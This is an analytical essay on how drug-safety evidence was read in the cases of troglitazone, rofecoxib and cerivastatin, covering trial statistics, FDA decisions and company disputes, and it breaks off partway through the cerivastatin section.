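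The FDA had the fuller data when it approved troglitazone on 29 January 1997. Its staff had not proposed to the panel that approval require regular liver tests. In August the agency also approved the drug for use alone or with sulfonylureas, an older type of diabetes pill (FDA, *Approval Package*, 1997).

Reviewers had some grounds for reassurance, since many drugs that mildly raise liver enzymes are harmless and both jaundiced patients had recovered. But those recoveries were almost no evidence that the next patient would be safe. Under Hy's law, about nine in ten such patients recover, so there was about an 81% chance that both would.

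The count of 48 abnormal tests may also have been too low. A company printout from October 1997, which emerged in lawsuits, listed 78 troglitazone patients with liver injury. Whitcomb testified that he had left out troglitazone patients whose injury he thought had another clear cause, but had counted placebo patients whatever the cause. He also defined "normal" differently depending on which laboratory tested the blood. He called 78 "a scientifically invalid number", and company lawyers defended his method as proper. Pfizer, which had bought Warner-Lambert, said the label communicated the risk of liver injury appropriately.

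Removing cases with another apparent cause from only one group biases the comparison. With 78 cases against 3, the relative risk is about 4.9 (confidence interval about 1.6 to 16), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Published research would not have given outsiders much warning either; the clearest evidence was in the company's trial data. *Performance of preclinical models in predicting drug-induced liver injury in humans* (Dirven, Vist and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the published animal and human studies of troglitazone and found no strong sign of danger in the standard liver measurements. In one study, 24 monkeys that received the drug for a year had lower enzyme levels than untreated monkeys.

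### From launch to withdrawal

Warner-Lambert began selling troglitazone in the United States in March 1997. On 10 October two of its executives telephoned Robert Misbin, the FDA doctor who had taken over from Gueriguian, and told him that patients were dying of liver failure. Misbin, who had recommended approval, went back to the trial data and concluded there was "a potential for a disaster".

Britain had approved the drug on 31 July. Glaxo-Wellcome, which sold it there, withdrew it on 1 December, after reports of six deaths and 130 cases of liver damage. Few if any of the serious cases can have been British. A later survey of 1,541 British patients found five possible liver injuries, none severe. British officials judged from cases elsewhere that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits. When they later considered allowing it back on the market, one of them told the FDA that it offered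 nothing other drugs did not.

The FDA had much the same evidence but kept the drug on sale and recommended blood tests. It tightened the recommendation three times, as the Los Angeles Times sets out:

| Date | Recommended liver tests | Confirmed liver-failure deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 1997 | Within two months, then every three months for the first year | Up to 4 |
| 1 December 1997 | Monthly for six months, then every two months for the rest of the year | 4 |
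| 28 July 1998 | Monthly for eight months, then every two months for the rest of the year | 21 |
| 16 June 1999 | Monthly for a year, then every three months | 35 |

In May 1998 Audrey Jones, a 55-year-old teacher, died in a National Institutes of Health (NIH) trial. The trial was testing whether troglitazone could prevent diabetes, so she did not have the disease. Of the 585 people taking the drug, she was one of two whose level of ALT, a liver enzyme, exceeded thirty times the upper limit of normal. The other recovered. Smaller increases were nearly as common on placebo, where 3.6% of people reached three times the limit, compared with 4.3% on troglitazone. The NIH dropped the drug from the trial within three weeks.

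When the FDA's advisers met again in March 1999, David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, told them that about 430 patients had probably suffered liver failure and that regular testing could not guarantee safety. The Los Angeles Times reports that they voted 11 to 1 to keep the drug on the market. *Troglitazone to remain on shelves for now* reports a vote of 8 to 4 on the narrower question of whether the drug's benefits outweighed its risk when patients took it with insulin or sulfonylureas. Three of the advisers had received money from Warner-Lambert or an affiliate, and the FDA had waived the conflict of interest.

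In June the agency stopped recommending troglitazone as a first treatment on its own, but approved a new use in combination with two other diabetes pills. Alastair Wood, a professor of medicine at Vanderbilt University, compared the label changes to putting up more and more signs at a cliff that people keep falling off, when it needs a fence.

By then the FDA had approved, or was about to approve, two related drugs, rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, which were much less toxic to the liver. Early in 2000 a group of FDA doctors pressed for troglitazone's withdrawal, and Misbin took his concerns to members of Congress. Warner-Lambert agreed to withdraw the drug on 21 March, by which time the FDA had confirmed 63 deaths from liver failure. *With demise of Rezulin, FDA suggests alternatives* reports that sales in Japan ended soon afterwards.

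### Why monthly liver tests failed

Blood tests were meant to reveal liver injury early enough for patients to stop the drug and recover. In November 1997 the FDA predicted that few if any patients who stopped in time would have permanent damage, but it had no study showing that testing would work.

In its 1999 letter to Congress, the FDA defended the policy on the grounds that most of the reported deaths were among patients whose doctors had not monitored them properly. It acknowledged in the same letter that it had no data on how many patients were getting the tests. Without that figure, the pattern of deaths is weak evidence that testing prevented any. If 95% of users miss their tests, about 95% of the deaths will occur in that group even if testing has no effect.

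Graham and his colleagues later used a health database to measure how many patients had the recommended tests, and LiverTox summarises their results. The share of patients tested before starting the drug rose from 15% to 45% as the warnings accumulated, and the share tested early in treatment rose from under 5% to 33%. But fewer than 5% had all the recommended tests. Even when a doctor orders the tests, a patient who may feel well has to come in for them every month.

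Full compliance would not have solved the problem, because the injury could progress too quickly. *Troglitazone-induced liver failure* (Graham, Green and colleagues, 2003) examined all 94 cases reported to the FDA, of which 89 were acute. In 19 patients, the liver went from normal to irreversibly damaged within a month. Only 11 of the 89 acute patients recovered without a transplant.

Rosa Valenzuela, aged 63, started taking troglitazone in a company trial in October 1998. Her liver tests were normal at the start and a month later. Thirteen days after the second test, her liver enzyme levels were more than thirty times normal, and she died in December. Her death certificate attributed the death to the drug and listed alcoholism among the contributing factors.

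Monthly tests can miss the period when liver damage is still reversible. If enzymes become abnormal ten days before the damage is irreversible, a test every thirty days will fall within those ten days only a third of the time, and the result still has to reach the doctor. Liver injury can also keep getting worse for days or weeks after a patient stops taking a drug.

Jones's death had a different cause. She should have been retested within two weeks of her first abnormal result, but the retest took five weeks, according to an email from Misbin that California Healthline describes. If even NIH researchers following a written protocol could miss the deadline, ordinary clinics were unlikely to do better.

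Graham's team inferred that most of the acute cases had probably progressed within a month. Nobody knew how fast the other 70 patients had deteriorated, and the team assumed they were like the 19 because they were clinically so similar. The 94 cases also exclude patients who avoided liver failure because a test caught a slow injury and they stopped the drug in time. The cases therefore show that monitoring failed many people, but not how many others it saved.

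### The dispute over the true rate

Estimates of how often troglitazone caused liver failure differ by a factor of more than 70:

| Source | Estimated rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Warner-Lambert, March 1999 | 1 in 45,000 | Company estimate |
| Faich and Moseley | 1 in 23,000 | Reported cases divided by patients treated |
| Hy's law forecast | 1 in 12,500 | Two jaundiced trial patients |
| FDA liver guidance | 1 in 3,000 to 10,000 | Trials before and after approval |
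| Graham, March 1999 | 1 in 1,800 | Presentation to FDA advisers |
| Graham and colleagues | 1 in 600 to 1,500 | Reported cases, corrected for under-reporting, at 26 months |

Faich and Moseley (2001), in *Troglitazone (Rezulin) and hepatic injury*, counted 83 reported liver failures among 1.92 million patients, who took the drug for a total of 1.6 million person-years. A liver specialist judged that troglitazone had possibly or probably caused only 49. Graham and colleagues started from a similar number of reports, 94, so the extra cases explain little of the gap, most of which comes from two choices about how to use the reports.

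One difference is the length of treatment. Patients took the drug for ten months on average (1.6 million person-years divided by 1.92 million patients), while Graham's team estimated the risk for someone who takes it for 26 months. If the monthly risk is constant, that person faces 2.6 times the average patient's risk, or about 1 in 8,900 instead of 1 in 23,000.

The other is under-reporting, since doctors' reports are voluntary. According to a summary by IRE (1999), an organisation of investigative journalists, Graham had told the agency's advisory panel that as few as 10% of the drug's adverse events were being reported, and the panel rejected this. If doctors had reported 10% of the cases, the rate would be 1 in 890 instead of 1 in 8,900, well within his team's later range. If they had reported half, it would be about 1 in 4,400. The two papers are therefore much closer than they look,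 and the main disagreement is about how many cases went unreported.

It is reasonable to think that doctors reported more than a tenth of the cases. Liver failure is dramatic, and troglitazone's link to it was widely publicized: Faich and Moseley counted 470 articles in the general press and 158 in medical journals that mentioned the drug's liver toxicity. The FDA told Congress that under-reporting might be less severe for troglitazone because of this publicity. Robert Zerbe, a Warner-Lambert vice president, argued that Graham's 1999 rate would have produced "an epidemic of liver failure", as California Healthline reported. His objection is weaker, because Graham's estimate implied about 430 cases in two years across the United States, and most doctors would never have seen one.

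Trials offer a check, because investigators follow every patient and know how many there are. The original trials had no liver failures among 2,510 people on the drug, the NIH trial had one among 585, and Valenzuela's trial had at least one among 2,607. Counting two cases among about 5,700 people gives a rate of 1 in 2,850. With so few cases, the 95% range runs from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 23,500, which covers almost all of the disputed estimates. Another patient died in a company trial in March 1999, and including that trial could raise or lower the estimate, depending on the trial's size.

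Insurance records also avoid the reporting problem. One large health plan recorded one acute liver failure among 7,568 troglitazone users in 4,020 person-years. That is about five times the rate in Faich and Moseley's paper, though a single case is compatible with either side's figures. Together, the trials and insurance records suggest that the true rate was several times higher than the reported one, but they contain too little data to confirm a rate as high as 1 in 600.

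The teams also disagreed about whether the danger declined. Faich and Moseley found that reported liver failures fell from 8.3 per 100,000 person-years in the first year of sales to 5.3 in the second and 2.7 in the third. They suggested that better monitoring and more careful choice of patients might explain the fall. Testing alone probably cannot explain it, because if a third of patients had early tests, and the tests prevented every liver failure among them, the rate would fall by only a third. Doctors may also have become less inclined to report a well-known reaction. Graham's team found that an individual patient's risk stayed elevated through at least the 26th month of use, which contradicted the company's claim that it dropped substantially after six to eight months.

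Graham and his three co-authors worked in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, and FDA cooperative agreements paid for part of their study. Graham had argued for withdrawal inside the agency while its senior officials defended the drug, so he had an interest in showing he had been right. Faich and Moseley's abstract names no employer or funder. They used reports made to the FDA and to Parke-Davis, the Warner-Lambert division that sold troglitazone.

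Regulators could decide what to do without settling the dispute. Even the 49 cases that Faich and Moseley's specialist accepted amount to about 30 per million person-years, at least thirty times the background rate of unexplained liver failure. A risk of that size might be acceptable for a drug that saved lives, but troglitazone had only been shown to lower blood sugar, and nine other pills already did that when it went on sale.

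## Harm that looks like ordinary illness: rofecoxib

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from 1999 until 30 September 2004, and by then an estimated 80 million people had taken it. Acute liver failure is so rare that a single unexplained case was evidence against troglitazone. Heart attacks, however, are common, especially at the ages when people tend to have arthritis, so a heart attack in someone taking rofecoxib did not show that the drug had caused it. The clot looks the same whether or not the drug helped to form it. Researchers could show that rofecoxib caused heart attacks only by comparing the rate among its users with the rate among similar people who did not take it.

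### How large a trial has to be

Suppose that 0.5% of a drug's users would have a heart attack each year without it, and that the drug doubles this rate. Among a million users, it would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks a year, compared with the Hy's law forecast of about 80 liver failures per million users for troglitazone. Yet a doctor with 100 patients on the drug would see one heart attack a year instead of one every two years, a difference nobody would notice. The drug would cause half of the heart attacks among its users, but no examination could show which ones. Spontaneous reports help little, because doctors seldom think to report an ordinary heart attack as a drug reaction.

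A randomised trial can detect the doubling if it is large enough. With $T$ person-years in each group, researchers should expect $0.005T$ heart attacks on placebo and $0.01T$ on the drug, a difference of $0.005T$. The variance of a count of independent events is about equal to its expected value, so the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.015T}$. Researchers usually want a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, and an 80% chance of getting that result if the effect is real. For both, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations:

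$$0.005T = 2.8\sqrt{0.015T}\quad\Rightarrow\quad T\approx 4{,}700$$

The trial therefore needs about 9,400 person-years in total, with roughly 24 heart attacks expected on placebo and 47 on the drug. If the drug raised the rate by only half, the trial would need about 31,400 person-years.

Merck had far less data when it applied for approval in November 1998. It gives the figures in *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), a long defence of the drug that it prepared for the FDA's advisers. The eight trials covered about 5,400 patients with osteoarthritis. The events in this table include heart attacks, strokes and other serious clots or circulation problems:

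| Comparison | Person-years (rofecoxib / comparator) | Patients with events | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 516 / 156 | 14 / 4 | 1.06 (0.34–3.23) |
| Ibuprofen, diclofenac or nabumetone | 1,657 / 706 | 34 / 16 | 0.92 (0.50–1.67) |

Patients in the placebo comparison took their pills for about 12 weeks on average. At a yearly rate of 0.5%, 156 person-years on placebo would produce less than one heart attack. The trials recorded two on placebo and three on rofecoxib. Merck concluded that the rates were similar, but the interval also included a tripling of the risk. The FDA's advisers reviewed these figures in April 1999, and the agency approved rofecoxib the following month.

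### A harm that pharmacologists predicted

Ibuprofen, naproxen and other conventional anti-inflammatory painkillers block an enzyme called cyclooxygenase, or COX, which has two main forms. COX-2 appears at sites of inflammation and contributes to pain and swelling. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, so blocking it can cause ulcers and bleeding. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, cite an estimate that these painkillers killed 16,500 Americans a year. Merck developed rofecoxib to block COX-2 while leaving COX-1 alone.

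Both forms of the enzyme also affect clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which makes them clump together and narrows blood vessels. Prostacyclin has the opposite effects, and the body makes much of it using COX-2. Aspirin prevents heart attacks by stopping platelets from making thromboxane. A drug that reduces prostacyclin without reducing thromboxane could make clots more likely.

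When Merck began its main osteoarthritis trials in June 1995, nobody had suggested this danger. Clinical pharmacologists including Garret FitzGerald, some of them working with Merck, suggested it a few months before those trials ended. They gave volunteers rofecoxib or celecoxib, a rival COX-2 inhibitor, and found that the level of a prostacyclin breakdown product in the volunteers' urine fell by 50% to 70%. They proposed that some of the missing prostacyclin would normally have come from blood vessel walls, and that losing it might promote clots. Merck included the rofecoxib data in its application to the FDA.

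The prediction of harm proved correct, but the evidence for it in 1998 was indirect. Nobody knew where the prostacyclin in urine came from, and Merck's later experiments in rabbits and dogs suggested that arteries make it with COX-1. Conventional painkillers also reduced prostacyclin about as much as the new drugs did. Other researchers had found COX-2 in the fatty deposits that line diseased arteries, and proposed that blocking it might prevent heart attacks by stopping the deposits from rupturing. Researchers therefore had one mechanism for harm and another for benefit, but could not estimate the size of either effect from them.

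Researchers can still use a predicted mechanism to decide which outcome to count. In the second half of 1998, Merck set up panels of outside specialists to review every possible clot in its future trials without knowing which drug the patient had taken. Merck did not run a trial designed to measure heart attack risk before it put rofecoxib on sale.

### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

In January 1999 Merck started VIGOR, a trial meant to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach than naproxen. Investigators at 301 centres randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to take 50 mg of rofecoxib once a day or 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. The rofecoxib dose was twice the highest recommended for long-term use, which made the test of stomach safety more demanding. The investigators excluded anyone who needed aspirin, since aspirin also damages the stomach. Half the patients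 were in the trial for at least nine months.

| Patients with a confirmed event | Rofecoxib | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcer, bleeding or other upper-gut event | 56 | 121 |
| Severe upper-gut event | 16 | 37 |
| Serious clot of any kind | 45 | 19 |
| Heart attack | 20 | 4 |

In the trial that tested rofecoxib's effects on the stomach, patients taking it had 21 fewer severe gut events than patients taking naproxen, but 26 more serious clots. The rofecoxib group had five times as many heart attacks in almost the same number of person-years, with a 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of 1.68 to 20.13. Each group had about 2,700 person-years, too few to reliably detect a doubling from 0.5%, so the difference was noticeable only because it was so large. Deaths from heart and circulatory disease were about equally common in the two groups.

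Bombardier and colleagues reported the result the other way round, as a lower rate of heart attacks on naproxen, with a relative risk of 0.2. This is arithmetically equivalent, but it implies that naproxen protected people. Like any trial whose only control is an older drug, VIGOR could not show whether this was true. The ratio would be fivefold if rofecoxib multiplied the risk by five and naproxen did nothing, if rofecoxib was harmless and naproxen prevented 80% of heart attacks, or if rofecoxib doubled the risk and naproxen prevented 60%. More patients would have made the ratio more precise without showing which explanation was correct. A placebo group would have shown this, but some people with painful arthritis would have had to go without an anti-inflammatory drug for months.

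Merck had reasons to believe that naproxen was protective. In a laboratory comparison, naproxen was the only conventional painkiller that almost completely stopped platelets from clumping between doses, as aspirin does. Ibuprofen's effect wore off, diclofenac's was weaker, and rofecoxib had essentially none. A similar drug, flurbiprofen, reduced further heart attacks by 71% in a trial of 464 people treated for a heart attack, but nobody had run such a trial of naproxen.

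The main difficulty was how much protection naproxen would have had to provide. For rofecoxib to be harmless, naproxen would have to prevent about 40% of heart attacks, even at the end of VIGOR's confidence interval most favourable to rofecoxib. Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled 11 observational studies of naproxen in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) and estimated that it prevented 14%, with a confidence interval of 1% to 25%. If so, the VIGOR result implies that 50 mg of rofecoxib multiplied the risk by about 4.3. Merck objected that many people in such studies do not take a full dose of naproxen every day, and that the evidence of protection was strongest in patients with rheumatoid arthritis, who are more likely to take one. This could explain some of the gap between 14% and 40%, but probably not all of it.

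The explanation hardly mattered to a patient choosing between the two drugs. Whichever drug was responsible, the risk of a heart attack was higher on 50 mg of rofecoxib than on naproxen, and the patient had to weigh that against a lower risk of stomach bleeding. The explanation mattered much more to someone who would otherwise take ibuprofen or nothing.

### Merck's evidence from people with Alzheimer's disease

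To test the naproxen explanation, Merck used two placebo-controlled trials already under way in about 2,090 older people with Alzheimer's disease or mild memory problems. Merck hoped that 25 mg of rofecoxib a day would slow or prevent the disease. The relative risk of serious clots was 0.85 (confidence interval 0.53 to 1.35) in September 2000 and 1.01 (0.67 to 1.53) in the final data.

These figures were good evidence against a large effect at 25 mg, but they did not rule out a rise of up to about 50% at that dose. They were weaker evidence about 50 mg. Merck noted that the trials were large enough to detect an effect as big as the difference in VIGOR. But a much smaller effect could injure thousands of people when millions take the drug.

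More troubling, 36 people in the same trials died on rofecoxib and 19 on placebo while taking their assigned pills or shortly afterwards, a statistically significant difference. Eleven of the deaths on rofecoxib and five on placebo were from clots. The investigators also followed most patients after they stopped treatment, unlike in many other Merck trials (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008). In the larger trial, another 17 people from the rofecoxib group and 5 from the placebo group died during that period.

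Merck argued that no single cause of death accounted for the excess. The lack of a common cause makes it less likely that clotting explains all the extra deaths. Merck also had later records for fewer than half of the patients who stopped treatment in the larger trial, and it had followed the rofecoxib patients for longer than the others. But the trials Merck used as evidence of safety had recorded almost twice as many deaths on rofecoxib as in the comparison group.

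### The three missing heart attacks

The VIGOR paper of November 2000 left out three of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib. It gave percentages instead of counts, so readers could not easily see the omission. The FDA published the full figures in 2001, and the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* assumed that the three had come to light too late for the paper. In 2005 lawyers suing Merck obtained a memo dated 5 July 2000. Citing it, *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) reported that at least two of the VIGOR authors had known about the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication. The editors also learned that someone had deleted other data on heart and circulatory events from the manuscript two days before submitting it.

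Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance, according to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal. The cut-off for heart problems was a month earlier than for stomach problems. Claire Bombardier, the lead author, told CMAJ (2006) that Merck had chosen the date before the events occurred, to give its panels time to review the cases. She and the other authors from outside Merck refused to correct the paper, arguing that the missing cases made no appreciable difference.

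They were right about the overall comparison, where the relative risk is 4.25 without the three cases and 5.0 with them. The omission mattered more to the paper's claim about who was at risk. The paper reported that 4% of the patients had a history of heart disease or stroke for which doctors should have prescribed aspirin, and that this group had 38% of the heart attacks. It found no statistically significant difference between the drugs among everyone else, so a reader could conclude that aspirin would solve the problem.

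All three missing heart attacks were among patients without such a history. Adding them changes the count in that group from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4, and raises the relative risk from 2.25 to 3.0. The confidence interval, now 0.91 to 12.78, still just includes 1. The complete data therefore did not prove that rofecoxib endangered these patients, but they weakened the case for reassuring them.

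Even if Merck chose the dates in good faith, a trial that counts a drug's benefits for a month longer than its harms is biased in the drug's favour. The journal's editors called the earlier cut-off for harms an "untenable feature of trial design".

### APPROVe and the 18-month threshold

APPROVe, the trial that ended rofecoxib's sale, tested whether the drug could prevent bowel polyps from recurring. Investigators randomly assigned 2,587 people who had had polyps removed to take 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo every day for three years. Merck had planned the trial before it knew the VIGOR results, and began enrolling patients in February 2000. The drug reduced the recurrence of polyps from 55% to 41%.

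In September 2004 an outside safety board recommended that the participants stop treatment, and Merck withdrew the drug a week after learning of this. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, reported that rofecoxib had nearly doubled the rate of serious clots. They also divided the trial into two halves:

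| Period | Rofecoxib events (per 100 person-years) | Placebo events (per 100 person-years) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64–2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77–13.32) |
| Whole trial | 46 (1.50) | 26 (0.78) | 1.92 (1.19–3.11) |

Merck concluded that rofecoxib became dangerous only after 18 months of use. If so, anyone who had taken the drug for less time was safe, and no shorter trial could have detected the harm, however many people it enrolled. Merck's lawyers also used the threshold to defend the company in court.

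The table only weakly supports a threshold. The confidence interval for the first 18 months includes a doubling of the risk, so the increase could have been the same throughout. The rate on rofecoxib rose only moderately in the second half, while the rate on placebo fell by two-thirds. Taking a placebo for 18 months should not prevent heart attacks, so chance may account for much of that fall.

More people also stopped treatment early in the rofecoxib group (32%) than in the placebo group (25%), and high blood pressure and swelling were among the main reasons. The published analysis counted only events during treatment or within 14 days of stopping. If the people most sensitive to rofecoxib stopped taking it early and had heart attacks more than 14 days later, those heart attacks were not counted.

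The authors had also made a statistical mistake. They had planned to use the logarithm of time to test whether the relative risk changed over time, but used time itself. The journal corrected the paper in 2006 and deleted the statement that rates were similar during the first 18 months, according to HealthDay's *NEJM Issues Correction on 2005 Vioxx Study*. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, wrote that the two groups generally began to diverge within four to six months in newly released data.

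Other trials suggest an early risk. In VIGOR, the groups' cardiovascular risks diverged after about a month. Kerr, Dunn and colleagues, in *Rofecoxib and Cardiovascular Adverse Events in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer*, found more heart and circulatory events among cancer patients on 25 mg of rofecoxib, although half the patients had taken their pills for 7.4 months or less. Patient Care's *Vioxx Trouble Started Early and Stayed Late* reports that Merck still defended the threshold after the correction to APPROVe.

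Merck's one other piece of evidence came from the Alzheimer's trials, where the rofecoxib group had fewer clots than the placebo group for the first 18 months and more afterwards. The company had noticed this by 2003 but dismissed it as chance, partly because its pooled data from all trials showed no such pattern.

APPROVe's investigators later tried to trace everyone for at least a year after treatment ended. In *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), they counted 59 heart attacks, strokes and related deaths in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group, a relative risk of 1.79 (1.17 to 2.73). The relative risk did not change much over time. The investigators cautioned that the numbers were too small for detailed conclusions about when the risk began, as quoted in MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity*. It more likely began early. If so, the approval trials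 missed the harm mainly because they had too few person-years, and enrolling more people for a few months each could have helped.

### When the evidence became strong

After rofecoxib was withdrawn, two groups of researchers asked how early pooling the trials could have revealed the danger. Jüni and colleagues used a cumulative meta-analysis, which pools the available trials and repeats the calculation whenever a new one appears. They counted heart attacks in 18 trials of people with arthritis or back pain, whatever the comparison drug. Joseph Ross and colleagues counted deaths and serious clots in 30 placebo-controlled trials with 20,152 participants (Medical Xpress, *Adverse heart effects of rofecoxib may have been identified years earlier*, 2009).

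| Data available by | Heart attacks, any comparison (95% confidence interval) | Clots or deaths, placebo only (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.30 (1.22–4.33) | 2.18 (0.93–5.81) |
| June 2001 | – | 1.35 (1.00–1.96) |
| End of 2001 | 2.24 (1.24–4.02) | – |
| April 2002 | – | 1.39 (1.07–1.80) |
| September 2004 | – | 1.43 (1.16–1.76) |

Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn rofecoxib several years earlier. Their estimate for 2000 depends heavily on VIGOR, which supplied 24 of the 52 heart attacks. Before they added VIGOR, the pooled trials had only 16 heart attacks and showed no sign of a difference. In the final data, the relative risk was 2.93 against naproxen, 1.55 against other painkillers and 1.04 against placebo. Jüni and colleagues found little evidence that these figures differed by more than chance. But the placebo estimate had a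 confidence interval of 0.34 to 3.12, so their test could easily have missed a real difference. The pooled result therefore did not rule out the possibility that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, rather than rofecoxib causing them. Their best argument against that explanation was separate evidence that naproxen protects people only slightly.

Ross's analysis avoids the naproxen problem and gives a later date. At the end of 2000 the interval still included a small benefit. By June 2001 its lower end had reached 1, and by April 2002 it was clearly above 1. The estimated effect was also much smaller than in VIGOR, perhaps because most of VIGOR's excess came from the double dose, from naproxen or from chance.

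Both analyses look more decisive in hindsight than they would have at the time. The researchers already knew that rofecoxib was dangerous when they decided which outcomes to count. Testing accumulating data four times at the usual 5% threshold also raises the chance of a false alarm to about 13%, so a borderline result in June 2001 deserved some caution. Merck ran its own pooled analysis throughout these years, counting a different set of outcomes, and reported no difference between rofecoxib and placebo.

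Part of the disagreement probably comes from counting different outcomes. In November 2004, Merck's chief executive told a Senate committee that the combined trials before APPROVe had shown no difference in "confirmed" heart events. Ross's team also counted events that investigators had reported but no panel had confirmed, and deaths from any cause, which would include the excess deaths in the Alzheimer's trials. Confirmation removes mistaken diagnoses but leaves fewer cases to compare. In APPROVe, investigators reported serious clots in 121 people, and the panels confirmed them in 72.

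By the end of 2000, Merck and the FDA had good evidence that high-dose rofecoxib was worse for the heart than naproxen, and some evidence that it was worse than taking no drug. This was enough to justify a prominent warning and an urgent trial. The case for withdrawal was much stronger by the spring of 2002, more than two years before Merck withdrew the drug.

### Merck's defence

Merck maintained that it had followed the best evidence available. It had sent the VIGOR results to the FDA and announced them publicly within weeks of getting them, and the label included them from 2002. Its placebo-controlled trials had seemed reassuring. It gave less weight to studies of medical records, which disagreed with one another and could mislead because insurers often reserved the new drugs for older and sicker patients. It also planned to measure the heart risk directly by combining APPROVe with two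 other placebo-controlled trials, for a total of more than 25,000 people.

That plan was reasonable, but Merck did not complete the protocol until October 2002, two and a half years after VIGOR. *Postmarketing Surveillance*, a 2004 editorial by Fontanarosa, Rennie and DeAngelis in the medical journal *JAMA*, criticised the FDA for never insisting on such a trial, even after the cardiologist Eric Topol and colleagues published a clear warning in 2001. Meanwhile, Merck kept promoting the drug, which was earning about $2 billion a year.

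A better argument for the company is that a placebo is the wrong standard for people in pain. Few people with severe arthritis would take nothing, and most of the alternatives could cause stomach bleeding. Some might also endanger the heart. In a placebo-controlled trial, celecoxib raised the risk of serious heart events by a factor of 2.3, and Bresalier and colleagues warned that conventional painkillers might have similar effects.

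### The number of people harmed and the 2005 vote

David Graham, the FDA epidemiologist who had argued for troglitazone's withdrawal, told the Senate in November 2004 that rofecoxib had probably caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. He reached that range by applying the relative risks from VIGOR and APPROVe to Americans' use of the drug. He had earlier estimated about 28,000 cases from his own study of patients in a large health plan.

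The higher range assumes that the relative risks in the trials also applied to ordinary patients and short courses of treatment, and that rofecoxib caused the whole difference in VIGOR. If naproxen was protective, the range is too high.

The estimate is even more sensitive to how often users would have had heart attacks without the drug. In the trials that Jüni's team pooled, people in the comparison groups had about 1.5 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years. Among middle-aged and elderly people in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, many of whom already had heart disease, the rate was about 11.6. With a relative risk of 2.24, a million person-years of treatment would cause about 1,800 extra heart attacks in patients like those in the trials and 14,000 in patients like those in Tennessee. Nobody could count the extra cases directly, so the true number remains uncertain by a factor of several.

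In February 2005 the FDA's advisers considered whether rofecoxib could return to the market. They agreed that it increased the risk of heart attack and stroke, but voted 17 to 15 that its benefits could still justify selling it. Merck never put it back on sale.

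## Harm from higher doses and drug combinations: cerivastatin

Larger or longer trials would probably have exposed rofecoxib's effect on the heart, but they would have helped less with cerivastatin, a statin that Bayer sold as Baycol, because many of the people it injured were using it in ways the approval trials had not covered. The FDA approved doses of 0.2 and 0.3 mg in June 1997. By July 2000 doctors could prescribe 0.8 mg, and some gave cerivastatin to patients who were also taking gemfibrozil, which greatly increased the amount of cerivastatin in their blood.

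When Bayer withdrew cerivastatin on 8 August 2001, the FDA knew of 31 American deaths from muscle breakdown. Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Bayer Baycol* reports the FDA's statement that deaths were most frequent at higher doses, in elderly patients, and particularly in patients also taking gemfibrozil, which 12 of the 31 had taken.

### Raising the dose to match rival statins

Cerivastatin was the most potent statin on the market per milligram, but Bayer launched it at such small doses that it lowered cholesterol less than its rivals could. Pharmacist's Letter's *Baycol (cerivastatin) from Bayer* advised readers to think of it as equivalent to simvastatin's lowest dose, 10 mg. Bayer applied to sell a 0.4 mg dose in August 1998 and a 0.8 mg dose in September 1999, and the FDA approved both.

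The larger doses lowered LDL cholesterol modestly more. According to the drug's last label, Bayer's *BAYCOL (cerivastatin sodium tablets)* (2001), eight weeks of treatment lowered it by 31% at 0.3 mg, 34% at 0.4 mg and 42% at 0.8 mg. Nobody had shown that cerivastatin prevented heart attacks, so its only proven benefit was an improvement in a surrogate endpoint.

Muscle damage increased much faster with the dose. Doctors detect it by measuring creatine kinase (CK), an enzyme that leaks from injured muscle cells. In a trial of 1.6 mg, a dose Bayer never sold, about 12% of patients had CK levels more than ten times the upper limit of normal, and some of them also had symptoms. CK levels that high with symptoms are one common definition of rhabdomyolysis. Psaty and colleagues quote company scientists who saw "an exponential increase of side effects from 0.8 to 1.6 mg".

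The trials of 0.8 mg were too small and short to measure the risk of rhabdomyolysis. In the four main trials comparing doses, about 730 people took 0.8 mg for eight weeks, or about 113 person-years. A later study found six cases among roughly 3,000 patients who had taken 0.4 mg, without gemfibrozil, for nine months on average. At that rate, one would expect about 0.3 cases in 113 person-years.

Like the troglitazone trials, the cerivastatin trials contained a warning. Older women with low body weight were more likely than other patients to have very high CK levels on the 0.8 mg dose. An FDA reviewer noted this on 6 July 2000, and the agency approved the dose 15 days later.

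### How gemfibrozil multiplied the dose

Gemfibrozil, a fibrate, lowers triglycerides, which are blood fats that statins usually have less effect on. Some patients have both high triglycerides and high cholesterol, so doctors had a reason to prescribe gemfibrozil with a statin. They knew the combination could be dangerous, because patients taking gemfibrozil with an older statin, lovastatin, had developed rhabdomyolysis.

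Rhabdomyolysis harms the kidneys because the injured muscle releases myoglobin, a protein that passes into the urine. The risk of rhabdomyolysis rises with the concentration of a statin in the blood, so anything that slows the body's removal of the drug acts like a higher dose.

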